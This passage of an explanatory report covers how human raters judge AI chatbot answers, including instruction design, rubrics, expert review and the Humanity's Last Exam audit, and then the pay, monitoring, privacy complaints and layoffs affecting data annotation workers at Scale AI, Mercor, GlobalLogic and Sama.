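People reliably spot large differences in quality. When Hosking and colleagues included replies to the wrong prompt, workers rated them below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A developer comparing a working model with a badly broken one can therefore trust ordinary raters, but fewer comparisons are that easy as models improve.

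People who know the subject can see smaller differences. Engineers use boron to slow a reactor's chain reaction. Someone who knows this can see that both reactor prompts ask for the same dangerous thing, while someone who doesn't can judge only by the wording. Knowing the product can also help. OpenAI's testers knew how the company wanted ChatGPT to behave, and some noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update when ordinary users didn't.

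The strongest support for a rating is an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If raters prefer one model's tax advice or code, a developer can check whether the advice leads to fewer mistakes on tax returns or how often the code fails later. OpenAI has noticed that many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, whose effects may take years to appear and depend on much besides the chatbot. Developers have little to check ratings of such advice against, even though it is an area where users' approval is especially likely to mislead.

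## How do the question and the instructions change the answers?

Two groups of raters can judge the same material differently if their tasks are worded differently. In one experiment, detailed instructions raised agreement between raters from slightly better than chance to a high level. In other experiments, changing only the answer format or the screen layout shifted the results. The designer of a rating task has to decide what to measure, what to tell the raters, how they should answer, who they should be, how long they get and what to do when they disagree.

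### Deciding what "helpful" means

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My two-year-old has had a temperature of 39 °C since last night. What should I do?" Answer A lists signs that the child needs urgent care, such as trouble breathing, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, or being very hard to wake. It also specifies the day to call a doctor if the fever hasn't gone. Answer B explains how to work out a dose of fever medicine from the child's weight, warns against aspirin, and suggests drinks and light clothing. It tells the parent to see a doctor "if you're worried".

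If the developer asks "Which answer is more helpful?", each rater has to decide what that means. Given two answers about a child's fever, a nurse may choose A because it could save the child's life in a rare case. A parent may choose B because most fevers pass and B explains what to do tonight. If the raters split evenly, the developer can't tell whether the answers are equally good or good in different ways.

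The developer can make the question clearer by splitting helpfulness into parts. It can ask raters whether the answer names the warning signs, whether it explains when to call a doctor, how to give medicine safely and how to keep the child comfortable, and whether a tired parent could follow it. This list already reflects a decision about what matters. For example, it leaves out warmth.

### Asking for opinions or setting a standard

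A designer can ask raters for their own view, as in "Is this answer easy to follow?", or ask them to apply someone else's standard, as in "Does it name at least three of the signs on this list?" In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first kind of instruction descriptive and the second prescriptive. They argue that designers should choose one deliberately.

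To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The kappa in the table is a version for more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
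| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the third group agreed with each other no more than those in the first, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Telling people to apply a standard apparently makes little difference unless the standard is spelled out. So a developer who gives raters a one-line definition of "helpful" is probably still collecting the raters' own opinions.

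Descriptive instructions suit a developer who wants to know how opinions vary, for example whether parents find answer A frightening. The raters then have to resemble the people whose opinions matter, and each item needs many raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected views from 641 people but on only 15 texts. Prescriptive instructions suit a developer who wants a model to follow one policy, such as a social media company's rules or a hospital's advice on fevers. The policy is also in writing, so outsiders can read it and object. But somebody has to choose which view becomes the standard, and may ignore the people the standard affects.

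Later work suggests that guidelines don't always produce agreement. The 24 linguistics students in Imamovic and colleagues' 2026 study had a semester of training and written guidelines, but did not reach high agreement. Their task was much harder than checking a fever answer against a list of symptoms. They had to apply a complicated theory of evaluative language, mostly to a language that wasn't their own, and had no time to discuss disagreements between rounds.

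### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

Once the instructions are settled, the developer has to decide whether raters will score each fever answer separately or choose between the two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same conclusion. People scored answers from Alpaca, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers separately collected pairwise comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the scores to preferences, so an answer that scored 5 counted as preferred to one that scored 4.

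Comparing two answers directly and scoring each one separately gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. In 45% of all pairs the difference was mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the one with more in it and found the other dull, while people scoring them separately marked the fuller answer down for not doing what the prompt asked.

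Raters disagree even when the form of the question stays the same, so some of this disagreement would have occurred anyway. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and the comparisons agreed on about 63% of pairs. Much of the 59.4% disagreement may therefore come from ordinary differences between raters.

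The researchers next looked at whether the choice between scores and comparisons could change which model wins. They had ChatGPT produce large sets of both and trained one reward model on each set. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. People then judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers, those picked by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the model trained on scores won 39.2%, and randomly picked answers won 33.9%. When people gave single scores instead, the score-trained model's win rate was 5 points above that of random picks, and the comparison-trained model's was 4.3 points above. This 0.7-point difference means little because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. It is safer to say that the comparison-trained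 model had a clear lead when people made comparisons but not when they gave scores.

An ordinary comparison also can't rank answers to different prompts against each other. In a later study, *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024), raters saw answers to different prompts and chose the one that served its own prompt better. This let them choose between two answers that had each lost an ordinary comparison. These comparisons were somewhat harder to judge. Agreement on summaries was 62%, compared with 69% for ordinary comparisons, though on general requests the difference was only about one percentage point.

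### The layout of the screen

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people labelled each tweet.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
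|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language on the next screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech on the next screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest share of hate speech across the layouts was a quarter above the lowest. Kern and colleagues suspect that most designers use the single screen because it needs the fewest clicks. That layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people ticked one box and moved on. Raters also found more hate speech when the question about it came first. In the last two layouts, people went through up to 50 tweets twice, so they may have been tired or bored the second time.

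The differences carried over to models. Kern and colleagues trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested all five on a mixture of labels from every layout. For offensive language, the mean of the accuracies on tweets with and without that label ranged from 77.2% for the model trained on single-screen labels to 80.2% for the best model. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These gaps are fairly small, and no layout was best at everything, so the researchers suggest using several layouts in the same project.

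Their models only sorted tweets, so the effect on a chatbot's training could be larger or smaller. More recent evidence on chatbots, such as the opposite scores for Ghafouri and colleagues' two reactor prompts, concerns the wording of the material rather than the screen raters see. A developer collecting ratings of the fever answers could vary the order of the questions between raters.

### Two rubrics with different winners

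A developer can turn the parts of helpfulness from the fever example into a rubric by giving each one points. OpenAI does something similar with physicians' criteria in HealthBench. Its test of biological research, *LifeSciBench*, has an expert-written rubric for every task. The table below marks the two fever answers against five criteria and gives two sets of points. A clinic that wants to catch emergencies might use the first set, and the maker of an app for looking after mildly ill children might use the second.

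| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Clinic's points | App's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least three warning signs | Yes | No | 5 | 3 |
| Says when to call a doctor if there are none | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Explains how to give medicine safely | No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Covers drinks and comfort | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Is easy to follow | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for A** | | | **8** | **5** |
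| **Total for B** | | | **3** | **6** |

A wins by 8 points to 3 under the clinic's rubric, but B wins by 6 to 5 under the app maker's. Even if the raters agreed on every yes and no, the winner would depend on how many points each item is worth. Moving one point from medicine to warning signs in the app's rubric would make A the winner there too.

The rubric does show the reasons for a score. The developer can see that A needs advice on medicine and B needs warning signs, which a vote for "more helpful" wouldn't reveal. Two raters who disagree can find the line of the rubric on which they differ. B gets no points for "If you're worried" because the criterion requires a specific time, and anyone who thinks that's unfair can object to the criterion.

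But a rubric can leave out things its author didn't think of. An answer could meet all five criteria and also tell the parent to put the child in an ice bath, and it would still get full marks. An answer with two warning signs gets the same zero as one with none. The marks also reflect little of how the advice fits together, such as whether the urgent part comes first. The developer can capture some of this by also asking raters for an overall judgement. If raters keep preferring an answer that the rubric marks low, a criterion is probably missing or has the wrong number of points.

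Some criteria should be mandatory. If missing an emergency is unacceptable, the developer can fail any answer that leaves out the warning signs, however good the rest is. Answer A would then win under both rubrics.

### Choosing people who can see the errors

Parents can judge whether an answer is easy to follow, but most can't tell whether a list of warning signs is complete. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) found a similar limit in translation. They re-examined entries from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and human translations. Professional translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity. The scoring usually deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, and it deducted 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Separately, crowdworkers scored each passage from 0 to 6.

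For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals who marked errors ranked both human translations at the top and the crowdworkers' top system seventh. For English to German, the researchers included a human translation that paraphrased as freely as possible. The professionals ranked it third and the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

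The two groups differed in both expertise and method, so this comparison can't show which caused the difference in results. But a separate group of professionals gave the simple 0-to-6 scores, and their rankings of the systems mostly matched those from error marking. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than method for ranking the systems. The two methods matched much less well on individual passages.

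Freitag and colleagues also argue that error marking is better at separating systems of similar quality. Their example is weak because it compares gaps on different scales. Two of the Chinese-to-English systems were 0.04 apart on the simple scores and 0.29 apart in error points, but those gaps are 29% and 35% of the distance between the best and worst machine systems on their respective scales.

Other researchers soon adopted the method. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) reports error marking for its main results and simple scores from professionals for smaller experiments, because simple scores are cheaper and faster. By 2023, error marking was the usual gold standard in WMT's tests of automatic scoring methods, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Experts who mark errors still vary, though,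 as Riley and colleagues' translators did in 2024.

When a question is about offence or harm, raters' attitudes and knowledge both affect their answers. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 crowdworkers label abuse of women in tweets for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023). The workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how much they labelled as hate speech and how often their labels matched those approved by a legal expert. Readers can rarely check for such effects, since the papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' double-checked sample did not report raters' politics.

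### Five minutes to check an answer

Experts also need time to use what they know. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, with $500,000 in prizes on offer. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees first gave feedback on each question, and then organisers and expert reviewers approved the best ones. But reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take "more than 5 minutes", as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

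In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had one of its agents and a group of human experts check the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse put the contradicted share more exactly at 29%, or about 93 questions.

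One question was how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable once opened in a sterile setting. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applied to vials, and that an ampoule should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. A reviewer might have noticed the problem within five minutes if they already knew the standard, but probably not if they had to find and read it.

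The audit doesn't show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented, because no comparison group of reviewers had more time. The exam's entry rule probably contributed to the errors too. A question reached human review only if leading AI models failed it, and a model that gives the right answer will fail if the official answer is wrong. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got through. If each attempt was a separate question and 5% had a wrong official answer, there would be 3,500 such questions. If the models failed all of them, these questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 before any person had reviewed them. FutureHouse itself blames the incentive to write questions that models get wrong.

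Raters of the fever answers would also be short of time. They can judge the tone in a minute, but checking a dose means looking up the medicine. If the developer allows only two minutes, raters need an option to say that they didn't check, or the developer will collect guesses that look like judgements.

### What to do with disagreement

In September 2025, Scale AI responded by adding a review to the exam's paper. Experts in that review disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's approach, according to the paper. The paper also notes that other difficult benchmarks show similar disagreement and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

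The number of objections needed to reject a question matters because more reviewers raise more objections, even to sound questions. If three experts each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions, independently, at least one will object to 27% of them, and two or more will object to only about 3%. Rejecting a question after one objection catches more bad questions than requiring two, but also discards more good ones. Even so, 18% is high for this exam, because its reviewers were told to look for an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question that divides experts doesn't meet that standard, whichever side is right.

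When raters apply a single standard, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. To help tell which, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline each rater used for each label, which designers of rating tasks rarely do. Suppose two nurses disagree about whether "she seems floppy" counts as a warning sign. If both cite the same line of the rubric, the developer should rewrite that line, but if one cites a different line, she may need more training.

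When the developer has asked for opinions, correcting the minority would defeat the purpose. The developer can instead keep every answer and train a model to predict their distribution. However, *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of such methods, cites an earlier review's conclusion that this takes many careful judgements on each item. For the fever question, 60 parents out of 100 might find answer A reassuring and 40 might find it frightening. A majority vote would record it as reassuring, so the developer would have no reason to write a calmer version for the other 40.

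## Who does the rating, and on what terms?

Raters range from office workers in Nairobi earning a few dollars an hour to American professionals who can earn $150. Vendors treat many of them as self-employed, so these raters lose income to slow weeks, unpaid training and cancelled projects.

### From $2 to $150 an hour

Raters in poorer countries earn the least. They work in the offices of outsourcing companies or at home through online task platforms. Vendors seldom publish what they pay in these countries, and the best-documented case is several years old. In late 2021 Sama, a vendor with a large office in Nairobi, agreed to label violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour, while Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also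 had to cover overheads, benefits and supervisors.

ICCR, an investor coalition that presses companies on social issues, reports that many platform workers in less developed economies earn as little as $2 an hour once their unpaid work is counted. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, describes people in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI. They reported in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates.

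Some employers in poorer countries pay much more. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya, a non-profit in India, paid people at least $5 an hour to record speech in Indian languages, nearly 20 times the minimum wage. Silva recounts that Fairwork, a research project run from Oxford and Berlin, surveyed platform workers around the world and found much worse conditions in poorer countries, even among people who did the same tasks for the same client at least as well as workers in richer countries. Worse work therefore does not explain the low pay at other employers.

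American generalists have recently earned about $14.50 to $21 an hour on projects with published rates. Experts earn several times as much, with rates reaching $150 or more by October 2026, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The same platforms recruit people who have lost jobs or can't find enough work in their own field, including writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

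An advertised rate applies only to paid hours, and a project can end at any time. If a lawyer gets 20 hours a week at $150 an hour for three weeks and then nothing for nine weeks, she earns $9,000 in twelve weeks. That averages $750 a week, the same as a steady 40-hour job at $18.75 an hour. She can do other work in the nine empty weeks, but she may not know in advance that they are coming.

### Hours that nobody pays for

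*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, has the best figures on unpaid time in the United States. The union's Alphabet Workers Union branch (2025) produced it with the campaign group TechEquity. The researchers surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if work was available every week.

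Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% got paid for that time. The table shows how unpaid waiting affects the median worker's pay of $435 a week.

| Unpaid waiting per week | Total hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 hours | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 hours | 37 | $11.76 |

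All three rates are above the federal minimum wage of $7.25, but even $15 is below California's minimum, which was $16.50 when the survey appeared. The table is only an illustration, because the people with the longest waits may not be the ones earning median pay.

Training adds more unpaid hours. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* interviewed more than 50 contractors for Scale AI's platform, Outlier, and for its competitors. At Outlier, training sessions and meetings were mostly unpaid. Unpaid training lowers hourly earnings most on short projects. An expert on $100 an hour who spends five unpaid hours learning the instructions effectively earns about $67 an hour if the project lasts ten paid hours, and about $95 if it lasts 100.

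Many platforms pay by the task, which moves the risk of slow work from the vendor to the rater. A task that pays $3 and should take ten minutes works out to $18 an hour, but a careful rater who needs 15 minutes makes $12 an hour. On some platforms, a client can also refuse to pay for work it judges inadequate. If it rejects one in five of her tasks, she makes $9.60 an hour.

In the union's survey, more than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A rater given too little time can either hurry or take longer and earn less per hour than the advertised rate.

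Unpaid time also makes it hard to tell whether raters earn the minimum wage. Scale AI told Silva that people on its Remotasks platform choose their own hours, that it pays them by the task, and that it has guardrails to keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. A worker there who counts time spent on waiting, training and rejected tasks could honestly report earning less than the minimum. To check the company's claim, an outsider would need its records of how long people worked and a rule for which hours count.

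### What workers get out of it

Unlike workers in many other jobs, a rater can often start without an in-person interview, work from home and stop when a child comes back from school. Someone whose illness or caring duties rule out fixed shifts may have few alternatives. AlgorithmWatch begins its investigation with John, a man in Brighton, England, who saw an advertisement for Outlier in December 2024, when he was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted to top up his income.

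*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study Scale AI commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, draws on a survey of about 900 American data workers. Of these workers, 91% said flexibility was their core reason for doing the work, and 94% said the extra earnings had drawn them to it. About 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly three-quarters hoped to use their new skills in later jobs in AI or technology.

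The Communications Workers of America survey found much more hardship. In it, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and the health programme Medicaid. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer. The union campaigns for better terms for these workers, so it had an interest in the result.

The findings are compatible, since a person can value flexible hours and still struggle to pay the rent. The surveys may also have reached different groups. Someone who rates answers for five hours a week on top of a salary has less to fear when tasks run out than someone who depends on 29 hours a week. No public register of data workers exists, so neither survey could sample from a complete list, and neither can show what share of the whole workforce is content. Even a random sample of 160 people would have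 a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with three for 900.

### Secrecy and screen monitoring

Raters usually sign confidentiality agreements, because the material they rate can reveal what a developer plans to release. The agreements also make it risky for raters to describe bad working conditions. The Communications Workers of America wants companies to let data workers organise without fear of breaching their agreements. Amazon, whose cloud service recommends data vendors to its customers, checks whether the vendors' employees sign such agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks those employees' working conditions, though Amazon replied that its general standards require all suppliers to keep workplaces safe and treat workers with dignity.

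Vendors also monitor workers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Outlier's August 2026 monitoring notice, software on some Outlier projects captures the worker's screen about once a minute and can in some circumstances record video. The captures can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal messages. Scale AI normally deletes the images after seven days and the video after 90, unless it selects them for an investigation.

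Scale AI can suspend an account or withhold payment based on automated checks of these captures, in severe cases because of a single image. A worker may refuse monitoring and stay on the platform, but can't start a paid session on any project that requires it. Refusing is therefore a real choice for workers with other projects available, but it leaves those whose only current project is monitored without work.

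The companies have reasons to check who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, with advertisements promising more than $1,000 a week. A developer that pays for a German doctor's judgement could instead get answers from someone who bought the doctor's login. But identity checks can also do harm. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported in April that Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach at another company. The breach allegedly exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial data and images of their screens.

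### The privacy complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Each complaint concerns an individual worker. The group filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, all under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that no single regulator leads the case because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU.

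noyb makes three allegations:

- Outlier let outside companies track people while they worked. The French complaint describes software that logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. Some of the trackers belong to LinkedIn, Facebook and TikTok.
- It repeatedly required workers to prove their identity with face scans, through a company called Persona.
- Scale AI failed to answer workers who asked for copies of their personal data.

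Scale AI told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect customers' confidential projects and pay people accurately. Fraud prevention could plausibly justify checking a face against a passport, but it is harder to see why Facebook or TikTok would need data from a page where someone is ranking chatbot answers.

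The appeal to consent also has a weakness. Popular AI points out that Scale AI's own notice on screen monitoring relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR rather than consent. This legal ground requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. European regulators are often sceptical of consent at work because people who need the money can't easily refuse. But the notice covers only screen monitoring, and the company may have other legal grounds for the trackers and face scans.

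No regulator has ruled on the complaints. The GDPR caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is greater. On Scale AI's 2024 sales of about $870 million, 4% would be about $35 million. noyb counts more than 900,000 Outlier workers worldwide, so an order to change how the platform works might matter more to the workers than a fine.

### Mercor closes Musen

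Pay can fall quickly when workers have no guaranteed hours, as it did at the end of a project called Musen. Contractors told Forbes that Musen's workers trained AI systems to recognise people and products in short videos. They labelled material rather than rating a model's answers, but had the same kind of contract as many raters. Mercor didn't officially name the client, but workers understood it to be Meta. At its peak, the project had about 5,000 workers, who earned $21 an hour.

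Some Mercor contractors had heard that the Musen project would run until at least the end of the year, but Forbes was told of pauses in the work and cuts to promised hours in the last few weeks. According to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Mercor told contractors on 11 November 2025 that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". It then offered them places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour.

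In *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, Wilkins quotes Business Insider's reporting on Mercor's offer email, which explained that the rate was lower because Nova would have steadier work and let people work more hours each week. Steadier work could matter to someone who had just been through weeks of pauses. But $16 an hour is 24% less than $21, so someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn the same $630.

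According to Wilkins, one contractor who joined Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Like others, the contractor had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to. Three workers considered $16 an hour particularly low for Mercor, where some contractors had earned as much as $60 an hour on other projects. Business Insider also reported that another worker described an earlier project that was replaced by a similar one paying $10 an hour less. That suggests Musen was not the only case, although it is one person's account.

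Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details were wrong, according to a summary of Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. The company stressed that its work is temporary and organised by project. This fairly describes the contracts, under which Mercor could end one project and open another at a new pay rate without cutting any worker's pay mid-job.

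If 5,000 people had moved to Nova and worked 30 hours a week, the lower rate would have saved $750,000 a week. The saving could have gone to Meta as a lower price, to Mercor as a higher margin, or to both. Neither company has published what Meta paid for the two projects, so outsiders can't tell which company wanted the cut.

### GlobalLogic dismisses Google's raters

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, supplies Google with workers who rate and improve answers from its Gemini models and its AI-generated search results. In 2025 it dismissed almost 250 of them, according to AFP. Silva notes that the dismissals came after workers had raised concerns about low pay and poor conditions.

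Part of the dispute was about unequal pay. WIRED reported in September 2025 that raters GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Two dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. They alleged that GlobalLogic had punished them for speaking up.

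The timing is consistent with that allegation, but also with an ordinary reduction in the work. One worker who asked for a reason was told only that the project was winding down. WIRED also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train an AI system that could take over some of the rating. A company could want fewer raters for that reason and still choose to dismiss the most outspoken ones, so knowing who lost their jobs would be more useful for judging the allegation than knowing how many did.

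GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED. Google replied that the raters were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Google and Meta have both taken a similar position in court. Under this arrangement, Google decides how much work there is and what it will pay for, but raters who want a raise have to ask a vendor that can't sustain one without Google's money.

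The two workers could at least file a complaint. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay or organise together, whether or not they have a union. The law doesn't cover independent contractors, so Mercor would have been free to drop a self-employed Musen worker for organising the boycott that some workers wanted.

### Sama loses Meta

A much larger job loss occurred in Kenya, where Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi on 16 April 2026 after Meta ended a major project there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work, and that changes to clients' programmes are standard in the industry. Meta said it had ended the relationship because Sama didn't meet its standards. Earlier in the year, workers had told journalists that they were reviewing intimate footage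 from Meta's smart glasses.

Former Facebook moderators had been in court with Sama and Meta since 2022 over their pay and mental health support, WHIO reports. Sama later stopped moderating content for Meta but continued to label data for Meta's AI. One worker, Grace, told Tech Policy Press that her team had worked in Meta's software and apps. If that was typical, Meta had a good deal of practical control over people whose legal employer was Sama.

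The Nairobi staff earned a few dollars an hour, but as employees they had legal protections against losing their jobs that Mercor's American contractors earning $21 an hour lacked. Kenya's Employment Act requires at least a month's notice of redundancy and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year worked.

Such rights depend on the employer being able to pay. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Workers who win a claim against Sama may now have to share its remaining assets with those creditors, which is one reason the moderators' lawyers wanted Meta in the case too.

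### Employee or contractor?

In the United States, the minimum wage, overtime and employers' contributions to social insurance generally apply to employees and not to independent contractors. The label in the contract doesn't settle which a worker is. Under California's test, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor must show all of the following:

- the worker is free from its control in doing the work;
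- the work falls outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

A vendor that sells ratings would struggle to show that rating is outside its usual business. Minute-by-minute screen captures would not help it show that workers are free from control. It could point out, as Scale AI does, that workers choose their own hours, but this addresses only part of the test. If workers won, the vendor could owe them for past waiting time, training time and overtime.

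Scale AI has faced several such disputes. In one, Chloe Agape, who started as a contractor in November 2023 and later became an employee, sued the company and the contracting firm HireArt in San Francisco in May 2025. She alleged wage theft and other labour law violations and asked the court to let her represent other workers. The US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale AI on the day she sued, according to Gazetteer SF. That left more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

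Private suits are hard to bring when workers have signed away the right to sue as a group. Silva cites a 2024 report that one platform Google used had required workers to waive this right. A worker owed $300 for unpaid training will rarely find it worth hiring a lawyer alone, but 10,000 such workers suing together would have a claim for $3 million.

The European Union has taken a different approach with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. If the facts indicate that a platform controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it can apply to a rater in Rome who works through Outlier.

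It also limits management by software, including for workers who really are self-employed. A person must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. Raters whose accounts stop working without warning may find this more useful than the presumption of employment, because they don't have to win a court case about their status first. Courts have had little chance to apply the new national laws to AI training because the deadline was so recent.

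Neither American nor European law helps a rater in Manila. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has been working on global rules for platform work. In 2025 its member states decided to aim for a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a vendor can move online tasks abroad far more easily than it could move a factory. Countries that compete for outsourced data work therefore have a reason to hesitate to ratify.

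### Scores, unions and strikes

Fairwork tries to pressure vendors by publishing scores out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers study company documents, survey workers, and interview both workers and managers. They award a point only when they have evidence for it, so a secretive company may score lower than its conditions deserve.

Silva identified at least 30 vendors that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fairwork had assessed only four of them, too few to describe the industry, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Scale AI called the assessment "overly subjective in key areas" and said it had invested in improving contributors' experience. Appen, another vendor, said it had since introduced rates that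 guarantee at least the local minimum wage.

Workers have also begun to organise. Kenyan data workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better conditions. In January 2026 staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose services to Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition, higher wages and better redundancy terms. Organising is easier for people who share an office than for contractors scattered across many countries, who may know one another only through a chat group that the vendor controls. Musen's contractors had to regroup on Reddit after Mercor shut down their Slack group.

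In 2023, Appen's American raters who worked on Google's AI won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Nothing public shows that the raise was the reason. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million, and at least 100 of its direct employees lost their jobs. Neither company has disclosed how many raters also lost their work.

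## What psychological harm does the work do?

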